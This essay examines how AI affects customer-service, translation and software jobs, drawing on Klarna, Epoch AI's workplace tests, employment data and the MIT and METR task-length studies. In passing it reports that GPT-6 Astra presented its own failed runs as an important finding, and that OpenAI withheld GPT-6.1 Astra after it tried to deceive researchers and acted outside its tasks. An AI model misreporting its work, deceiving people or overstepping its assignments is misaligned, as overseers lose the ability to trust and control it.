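If a human agent costs $40,000 a year and one copy does one agent's work, the cheaper training pays for itself within a year at 55 copies and the thorough training at 541. For a company with 10,000 agents, the difference in price is small relative to payroll, so it might as well buy the thorough training. Training 10,000 people for even $5,000 each would cost $50 million, and the company would have to pay again for every replacement. A shop with ten agents couldn't afford either kind of AI training on its own and would need a supplier that trained one AI for many similar shops.

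Patel also expects data to become more valuable. He points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but would still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its self-driving software. The equivalent in customer service is an archive of old conversations, and many companies already have a large one.

### Learning from the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studies a company that used such an archive. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small firms' questions about business software by chat. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The assistant's developer had trained it further on the company's past conversations, marking those the best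 agents had handled. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and technical documents, and the agent decided whether to use them.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The 2023 working paper reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for the newest and least skilled agents. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months of experience.

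The likely explanation is that the software passed on the best agents' practices. Less skilled agents started to write more like skilled ones, and people who had used the assistant for a while kept some of their improvement when it was out of service. But finding the right document faster would also help beginners most, so some of the gain may not have come from imitation.

The assistant was most useful for moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to solve the common ones, and the archive had too few examples of the rarest. The economists also ask whether the best agents deserve a share of the gains, since their conversations helped train the software that let their colleagues catch up.

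If each agent solves 15% more problems an hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100. An employer could make that cut quickly by not replacing agents who leave. According to one industry estimate, 60% of contact-centre agents leave every year, so 13 out of 100 would be gone in less than three months.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, went further and let AI answer customers directly. In February 2024 it launched an assistant built with OpenAI. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, according to company figures reported by TechRadar. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

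No company could have trained 700 people that quickly, and attrition couldn't have absorbed the change either, since annual turnover of 60% is only about 5% a month.

Most of the conversations were probably easy, however. Split among 700 agents, 2.3 million chats in a month is nearly 3,300 each, or about 20 an hour for someone working 21 eight-hour days. The agents in the economists' study solved about two problems an hour. Many of Klarna's customers presumably just wanted to know when a payment was due or whether a refund had gone through.

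Klarna has updated its estimate several times:

| Date of Klarna's statement | Equivalent full-time agents | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million expected for 2024 |
| March 2025 | More than 800 | $39 million in 2024 |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million, period unclear |

The March 2025 figures come from Klarna's filing to sell shares to the public, which The Information covered. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported the November figures and described the workload as up from 700 at the beginning of that year, but Klarna had already reported 700 at the launch and more than 800 by March. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment research company Sacra, gives the latest available figure, "more than 850" in early 2026. The assistant took on a great deal of work in its first month, and its workload has grown by only about a fifth since. Some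 of that growth may reflect more customers. Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier.

Klarna's savings of $39 million, divided by 800 agents, come to nearly $49,000 each, enough to cover a full salary in many of the countries where companies hire support staff. The Information called the savings "pitifully small", and for Klarna they were, at about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue of $2.8 billion.

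These figures don't count the people who lost their jobs. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna outsources its customer service, so most of the agents whose work the AI took over worked for other companies. Those companies may have dismissed them, moved them to other clients or hired fewer new people. Klarna's customer service cost per transaction fell by 40% between early 2023 and early 2025, according to Finextra (2025). That suggests Klarna was paying for much less human work, although the period begins almost a year before the assistant's launch.

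Klarna's workforce also shrank by about 40% between 2022 and early 2025. The drop can't simply be credited to the assistant, because Klarna had laid off about 700 people in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. TechRadar points out that those layoffs had nothing to do with the assistant, despite the matching number. Klarna later stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left, though Customer Experience Dive reports that it also laid people off in 2024. That August, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, talked of eventually having about 2,000 employees but set no deadline.

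Klarna's technical staff fared better than the rest. Finextra reports that their share of employees rose from 36% to 52%. For every 100 people Klarna employed in 2022, the number of technical employees fell from 36 to about 31 by early 2025, while the number of other employees fell from 64 to about 29, a drop of more than half.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. The satisfaction figures from the launch could still be accurate, because if most customers ask when a payment is due, the average can look fine even when someone disputing a fraudulent charge gets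 terrible service.

Klarna seems to have brought people back mainly for cases that the AI handled badly. The assistant's workload was higher that November than at the launch, although news coverage often presented the return of human agents as Klarna giving up on AI. Sacra describes human support as becoming a "VIP treatment" service, and says that Klarna is testing an "Uber-like" system that lets it call on more people when demand rises. That would suit Klarna, but these jobs would probably have less predictable hours than the ones they replaced.

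Klarna is also moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. In November 2026, it gave a small group of users a separate assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

### What the copies share and what each one forgets

Every copy of a customer-service AI has the same weights and can read the same product list, refund policy and instructions. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, it edits one document and every copy can apply the new rule in its next conversation. A company with 700 human agents would send them all a memo, and some agents wouldn't read it.

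What a copy learns during a conversation doesn't automatically spread to other copies. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so each copy relies on its context, the text it can read at that moment, such as its instructions, the customer's messages and any documents it has opened. The next conversation starts with a fresh context unless the software has saved something from the last one.

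Suppose one copy of the AI works out that a courier's tracking page is a day behind, so parcels marked as missing have already arrived. A human agent would mention this to the person at the next desk. Without a shared record, hundreds of other copies would each have to work it out again. If the first copy can write a note that all the others read, they will know within seconds. A wrong note would spread just as fast, so someone has to check the notes. The company also has to keep one customer's private details out of another customer's conversation.

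Patel's mega-Sundar depends on solving this problem, and he doubts that AI companies will solve it soon. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares teaching current AI to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched the instrument, reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes get, nobody learns to play well this way. Patel argues that employees are valuable largely because they build up knowledge of the workplace, learn from their failures and find small improvements. If AI can't do this, an upgrade may be smarter and still need constant correction from a person.

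People who expect faster replacement reply that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. It can read the firm's files before it starts, and its developer can retrain it on examples of good work. Even if an AGI needed six months to learn accounting at a firm, the firm would wait only once. A supplier could sell a version that already knew accounting, so each customer would only have to teach it how their own firm works.

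These methods will probably work better in some jobs than in others, because each has its own drawbacks. At Kimi K3's price of $3 per million tokens, reading 100,000 tokens of notes before every letter would add 30 cents to a letter that otherwise costs 4.5 cents, although many suppliers give a discount for text that the model has read recently. Written instructions help only if someone can put the knowledge into words, which is Patel's point about the saxophone. Retraining can work from examples instead, as it did at the software company, but it needs many of them. It can also make a model worse at other things, so a firm would normally test a retrained version before using it rather than retrain after every mistake.

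Customer service suits all these methods unusually well. Thousands of people ask the same questions, the company keeps a record of the answers, and a company that outsources the work has already written down its rules for the contractor's staff. It would be much harder to replace an office manager who has spent ten years learning which suppliers deliver late and which colleagues don't work well together.

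### Testing AI on one employer's work

Most tests of AI models leave out much of what makes a job difficult. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three tests based on paid digital work and concluded that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks were too well defined and self-contained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work.

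In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against a checklist of what it expects from its employees.

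The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

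Newer models did no better at meeting the full standard in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one report to the next, less than a month later, but Epoch still couldn't hand over any of the tasks.

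A simple calculation shows how that can happen. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it will do so about 67% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. As with post-editing in translation, the employer saves a lot only when it can stop checking the model's work.

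The models' mistakes could also limit how well they learn on the job. On research tasks they tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. A copy that can't recognise better work is unlikely to write useful notes for the other copies. But Epoch's test didn't give the models a chance to learn from criticism, whereas a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft and do better on the second. The test also reflects the standards of one small research organisation, which may be stricter than those of many employers.

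Firms may give some work to AI before the AI meets the standard for employees. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, so a firm that is satisfied with its contractors could replace them before its employees. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, though its staff still have to decide what the chart should show.

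## Software development: frequent upgrades and fewer new jobs

Programmers have received AI upgrades more often than translators or customer-service agents. In 2023 most of them used AI by copying short pieces of code from a chat window. By the end of 2025 they could describe a bug to an agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own, and come back later to a tested fix. No single release accounts for most of that change. US employment in coding has kept growing, though more slowly, and young people looking for a first job seem to have lost the most.

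### A new model every few weeks

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could write a short program from a description, but at first it couldn't run the program to see if it worked. SWE-bench, a common test of later models, requires them to repair real faults in open-source software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a rise in the best score from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. This rise came in several steps. The table follows one developer, Anthropic, using scores from its launch announcements.

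| Release | Date | Weeks since previous row | Faults repaired | New for programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | – | 33.4% | Wrote, edited and ran code when given the tools |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 18 | 49.0% | Operated a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 18 | 62.3% | Came with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs tests |
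| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 12 | 72.7% | Worked on one task for several hours |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 11 | 74.5% | Made more precise corrections in large programs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 8 | 77.2% | Worked for more than 30 hours in some trials |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 8 | 80.9% | Cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 |

The score more than doubled in 17 months, but no release added more than 16 points. The later gains look small partly because the test had few faults left to repair. For an employer, the increase in unsupervised working time from minutes to hours probably mattered more than the last few points.

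Releases continued in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which could divide a job among several agents, came out in February. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Anthropic's best model changed from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 between Epoch's October and November tests.

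At this pace, a firm that takes six months to approve new software will skip some versions, so its upgrades will be larger than the steps between the developer's releases. A company that moved straight from the June 2024 model to the May 2025 model would have gone from 33% to 73% in a day.

### Changing the model for everyone

In a finished product such as ChatGPT, the developer chooses which model answers by default and can change it overnight. A company that builds its own software on a model sends requests to the developer's servers, and each request includes the model's name. To upgrade, the company changes that name, often in one line of code. Some names always lead to the newest version, while others refer to a fixed version that works until the developer retires it. The company still has to test the new model, because it may format answers differently or ignore an instruction that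 the old one followed.

OpenAI showed how abrupt a default switch can be on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 700 million people were using each week. It also removed GPT-4o and several other models from the menu. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer tone and others because they had built routines around a particular model. The software meant to send harder questions to a slower, more capable version of GPT-5 also broke down for part of the first day. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. Everyone else stayed on GPT-5, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Businesses whose own software requested GPT-4o by name could keep using it throughout.

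The switch to GPT-5 also changed more for some users than for others. Paying customers could already choose a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, so GPT-5 was a modest improvement for those who did. Most free users had never tried one. Altman said a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Even after OpenAI gave everyone the better model, more than nine in ten free users weren't using its most capable mode on a given day.

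### When a developer withholds a model

Customers get only the upgrades that a developer releases, so release policy also affects the size of each step. The 71.7% score in 2024 came from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced that December but didn't release until April 2025. At the end of 2024, the best Anthropic model available to customers repaired 49% of the faults.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, and Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite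 Meet the Bar'*.

Suppose GPT-6.1 could take over 3% of a programmer's work and the next version another 3%. A firm that could buy only the second version would see 6% of the work taken over at once. Holding back several versions in a row could therefore make the change sudden for firms, even if the models had improved steadily.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows little sign of that, since it scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra in Epoch's test of real work. But the test's eleven tasks are too few to settle the matter, and making a model behave better may reduce some of its ability. Customers could also get improvements from another company, since Anthropic's newest model scored higher than its predecessor. Withholding a model makes the next upgrade much larger only if the developer is well ahead of its rivals or if they all withhold models at the same time.

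The reason for the cancellation matters for jobs, though. A model that exceeds its instructions is most dangerous when nobody is supervising it, which is also when AI saves employers the most money. Developers may therefore wait longest to release the upgrades that could replace the most people.

### Why eight times as much code didn't mean eight times as much software

Faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a programmer's job. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up the building. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. If AI made coding instantaneous, a developer at the low end would get about 10% more done, and one at the high end more than two and a half times as much.

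The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. One would expect that gain in releases if AI had removed about 23% of the work behind each one.

If customers wanted no more software than before, companies would then need only 77 developers instead of 100. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that customers will want much more, as translation customers did when prices fell, partly because cheaper software leads to new and better products. In this example, employment would rise if demand grew by more than 30%.

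The essay goes further and predicts that better AI won't replace software engineers, because deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it don't depend on the AI's ability. The argument is persuasive about responsibility, since a bank will want a person to answer for its payment system, but less so about testing and finding faults. Those tasks take up much of the rest of the job, and agents have been getting better at them with almost every release.

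### Coders are still growing in number, but slowly

Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, looked for an effect on US programmers as a whole in *AI and Coder Employment*. They used a monthly household survey to count people in ten occupations where programming is an important skill. These "coders" made up about 3.7% of US workers in 2022. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where at least a tenth of the workers are coders, their number stopped growing.

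Coders might simply have been working in industries that ran into trouble. To test this, Crane and Soto split the growth in coder employment into two parts:

growth in coders = Σ sᵢgᵢ + Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry i, gᵢ is that industry's growth and cᵢ is the growth in its number of coders. The first part is how much coder employment would grow if every industry kept the same proportion of coders. If 40% of coders work in an industry growing by 5% and the rest in one growing by 1%, coder employment should grow by 2.6%. If it grows by only 0.6%, the 2-percentage-point shortfall is specific to coders.

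With this correction, growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT. By early 2026, that would add up to roughly 9% fewer coders than there would otherwise have been, even though the total had risen. The correction doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affected coders in particular, such as companies hiring too many of them during the pandemic. But the slowdown still appears when the economists leave out the pandemic period, or all of 2022 and 2023.

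### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied who missed out on new jobs, using records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for other firms. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, divided them into five groups, and tracked employment by age in each group.

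Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Because fewer than a tenth of the workers are aged 22 to 25, total employment in the most exposed occupations still rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for all workers.

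Software developers follow this pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. In a newsletter about the study's 2025 version, Sivan reports that employment among the youngest developers fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. Employment also fell among young customer-service representatives, and the overall gap barely changes when the economists exclude computer occupations.

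The decline came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as in less exposed jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, not in those where they use it mainly to learn or to improve their own work. Base pay hardly changed, unlike the translators' rates, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

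Graduates' earnings did fall. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a study comparing college majors by economists affiliated with the Census Bureau. For graduates of the most exposed majors, including computer science and accounting, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. ADP's records wouldn't show this as a pay cut, because a computer science graduate waiting tables would be recorded as a waiter. Restaurants also took in young women after the telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators.

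The gap did not widen faster once coding agents could work for hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and at 19% eleven months later. It widened by about 0.47 points a month in the first period and 0.36 in the second. If each better coding model had an immediate effect on hiring, the second rate should have been higher. The comparison is rough, since the economists calculated the first figure from an earlier set of data, but it suggests that employers adjust hiring gradually even when the technology changes every eight weeks.

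### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The most obvious problem is timing. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points out that AI could do little in 2022, and that two studies found hiring in exposed occupations declining before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, which makes borrowing more expensive and expansion less attractive. The dashboard's results support part of this criticism. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier falls.

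However, interest rates don't seem to explain the whole gap. Young workers' employment fell 17.9 percentage points further in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, and 17.8 points further after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. AI has little effect on many of the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may not suit office work very well, but the gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

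Over-hiring explains more of the longer decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the early pandemic, then fell by about 30. The fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment below its pre-boom level.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, shrinking the gap from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or if demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect.

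The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points), but they disagree on education, health and public administration. The result is therefore more reliable for software and similar office work than for the whole economy.

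Other economists mostly blame a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but rarely add to them. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that this hurts young people first because they need vacancies, whereas older workers already have jobs. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* also considers AI an unlikely cause. Capital Analytics Associates' *Low-hire, low-fire market still strains young workers* reports an estimate by St. Louis Fed researchers that the slowdown added 2.2 percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment and AI-related changes in hiring added 1.68. But the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* explains that the researchers measured AI by counting job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and employers can want different skills from beginners without replacing them with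 software.

### 1.5 million missing office jobs

The same uncertainty affects a broader estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

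The 1.5 million figure depends on how far the old trend would have continued, which nobody can observe. The fall of 700,000 is more certain, although it starts soon after a hiring boom. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes. They also find that in industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

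Attrition could easily produce a fall of this size. Even at half the national quit rate, or about 12% a year, nearly 4 million office workers would leave their jobs each year. Employers could cut 200,000 jobs a year by leaving about one vacancy in 20 unfilled.

Layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect on software jobs, partly because companies exaggerate AI's role in them. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* says the payments company Block blamed AI for 4,000 job cuts after more than tripling its workforce during the pandemic. The essay also cites a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. New York State asks companies to say on their mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

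### Telling attrition from a weak job market

The evidence fits gradual replacement through attrition, at least for junior office workers, and AI is probably responsible for some of it. A general slump would explain why young people fare worse than older ones. It less easily explains why they fare worst in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, or why the most exposed young workers fared worse in states where people use AI more. But from outside, a firm that has stopped replacing its junior developers because of AI looks much like one that can't afford them.

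One way to tell whether AI or a shortage of money is reducing hiring is to compare the share of departing workers a firm replaces in different jobs. Suppose 20 of its 100 junior developers leave and it hires 10, while it replaces nearly all the electricians who leave. A shortage of money should reduce hiring in both groups, unless the firm also needs less software. If its developers are producing as much software as before, AI is the more likely explanation. This comparison can't be made with public statistics, because official hiring rates don't combine age, occupation and AI use.

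So far, comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't suggest that adopters add entry-level jobs. Semafor reports a study by Ramp, a business payment card company, in which firms' workforces grew by 10.2% in the two years after they adopted AI, and their entry-level employment grew even more. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because growing firms may be the ones most willing to spend money on AI. But it is evidence against the idea that firms generally stop hiring beginners once they have AI.

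A recovery in hiring would be the clearest test of whether the weak market was mostly to blame for the drop in new jobs for junior developers. If they benefit as much as everyone else, it was, but not if hiring recovers everywhere except in the jobs that AI can do.

Fewer people quit in the weak market, so attrition cuts jobs more slowly. Firms that hire few beginners also end up with older staff, who usually change jobs less often. If only 80 of the thousand clerks had quit in the first year, instead of 150, the first upgrade would have forced 20 layoffs.

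## The MIT study: do AI abilities jump or rise steadily?

Researchers at MIT FutureTech measured AI's abilities by having experienced workers rate its attempts at thousands of job tasks. This is more direct than using hiring records, which can't show whether AI improves in jumps because employers react late and for many reasons. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models got better at short and long tasks alike, by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

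### Two patterns of progress

The title refers to two ways AI could progress. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", it gets somewhat better at many tasks at once. These are two ends of a scale, and rising-tide progress can also be fast.

The case for crashing waves starts with tasks that have many steps, where one mistake ruins the result. As with the long checklists in Epoch's test, a small gain in reliability can make a large difference. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 700-step task less than once in a thousand attempts, but at 99.9% it finishes about half the time. People who do such tasks for a living would suddenly face competition from AI. Under a rising tide, they would have seen AI's attempts become usable a little more often each year.

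### Rating AI on 6,648 tasks

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long with all the information needed to complete it. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

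In one five-minute example, a restaurant's till has failed and a worker has to write out three bills for a table of five. Appetizers are half price, and food and alcohol have different tax rates. One model put the full $6 price of a shared plate of calamari on each of two bills. In a week-long example, the worker has to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

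The researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five of the models answered each example in no more than 700 words. The raters lived in the United States, had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They also estimated how long each task would take a person. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, partly because some raters rushed or contradicted themselves. They ended up with 60,845 ratings.

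Raters scored each answer as a manager would, on a scale of 1 to 9. Answers scoring 1 to 3 need substantial or complete redoing, those scoring 4 to 6 are useful after editing, and those scoring 7 or more are usable without edits. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

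### A flat curve that moves up

Mertens and colleagues describe the relationship between success and task length with a logistic equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

Here p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, and T is the number of minutes the task would take a person. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number α sets the height of the curve, and the slope β is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long.

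The researchers estimate β at −0.27. A success rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Making the task ten times as long lowers the log-odds to 0.14, or a success rate of about 53.4%. So models that succeed at 60% of half-hour tasks should succeed at about 53% of five-hour tasks.

The slope varies by type of work. It is −0.39 for personal care and −0.14 for office and administrative support. The researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero in about half of the job families. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, which ranked highest only because the study tests the written parts of those jobs.

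Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, while newer models did better at every length. The slope was −0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025, so the curve moved up with almost no change in shape. Because the curve is also flat, each improvement is spread over many tasks. The stable shape alone doesn't rule out crashing waves, because a steep curve can move up the same way.

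### Why failures halve in years while task length doubles in months

The study found that the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, while the length of task that models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Both can be true because the success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length of task that models can handle at a given success rate.

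For the best models available in each quarter, the researchers add the release date to the equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀ T + 0.411 R

R is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the model's release. Each year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds, while doubling a task's length subtracts 0.308 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.093. Progress therefore offsets a doubling in 0.093 / 0.411 = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. A full year of progress offsets an increase in length of about 22 times.

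The equation gives these success rates for models released in mid-May 2024 and a year later:

| Time a person would need | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 77% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 69% |
| 32 hours | 50% | 60% |

In a year, the length of task at which models succeed 60% of the time rises from 1.5 hours to 32 hours. This large increase reflects a modest gain in success rate, because models could already do half of the 32-hour tasks and the year added ten percentage points. On 1.5-hour tasks, failures fell from 40% to 31%. At that pace, they would take about 2.6 years to halve.

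If the slope were −2 instead of −0.308, the same yearly gain in log-odds would make the tasks only 60% longer, and a doubling would take nearly 18 months. AI's success rate on any given task would still rise at the same speed. A short doubling time can therefore mean that AI is improving quickly, or just that task length has little effect on its success rate.

At the strictest standard, a score of 9, progress is faster than at the minimum standard when measured by task length, which doubles every 1.6 months, but slower when measured by the failure rate, which takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate. That is the better choice for an employer because it indicates how often the work is usable.

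### METR's steeper curve

The best-known evidence for crashing waves comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research, that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. They calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In their equation,

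log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Here β is positive, and a larger β means a steeper fall in success as tasks get longer. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, and doubled about every seven months.

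METR's success rates fall far more steeply with task length than MIT's. The tasks a model completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completed half the time. The log-odds of success are 1.39 at 80% and zero at 50%, so a fivefold increase in length lowers them by 1.39. A tenfold increase would lower them by about 2, roughly seven times as much as in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues get a slope of −1.08 from METR's data, which is still four times as steep as their own. This slope may be shallower than −2 because a single curve fitted to models of very different abilities is flatter than the curve for any one of them.

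The slope and the doubling time determine how long a typical task of a given length takes to go from 10% success to 90%. METR has since updated its measurements, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The last row of the table assumes that the slope hasn't changed.

| Measurement | Fall in log-odds for a task ten times as long | Doubling time | Time from 10% to 90% success |
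|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, written job tasks | 0.31 | 2.7 months | 10.7 years |
| METR, 2019–2025 | About 2 | 7 months | 4.3 years |
| METR, latest report | About 2 | 3.6 months | 2.2 years |

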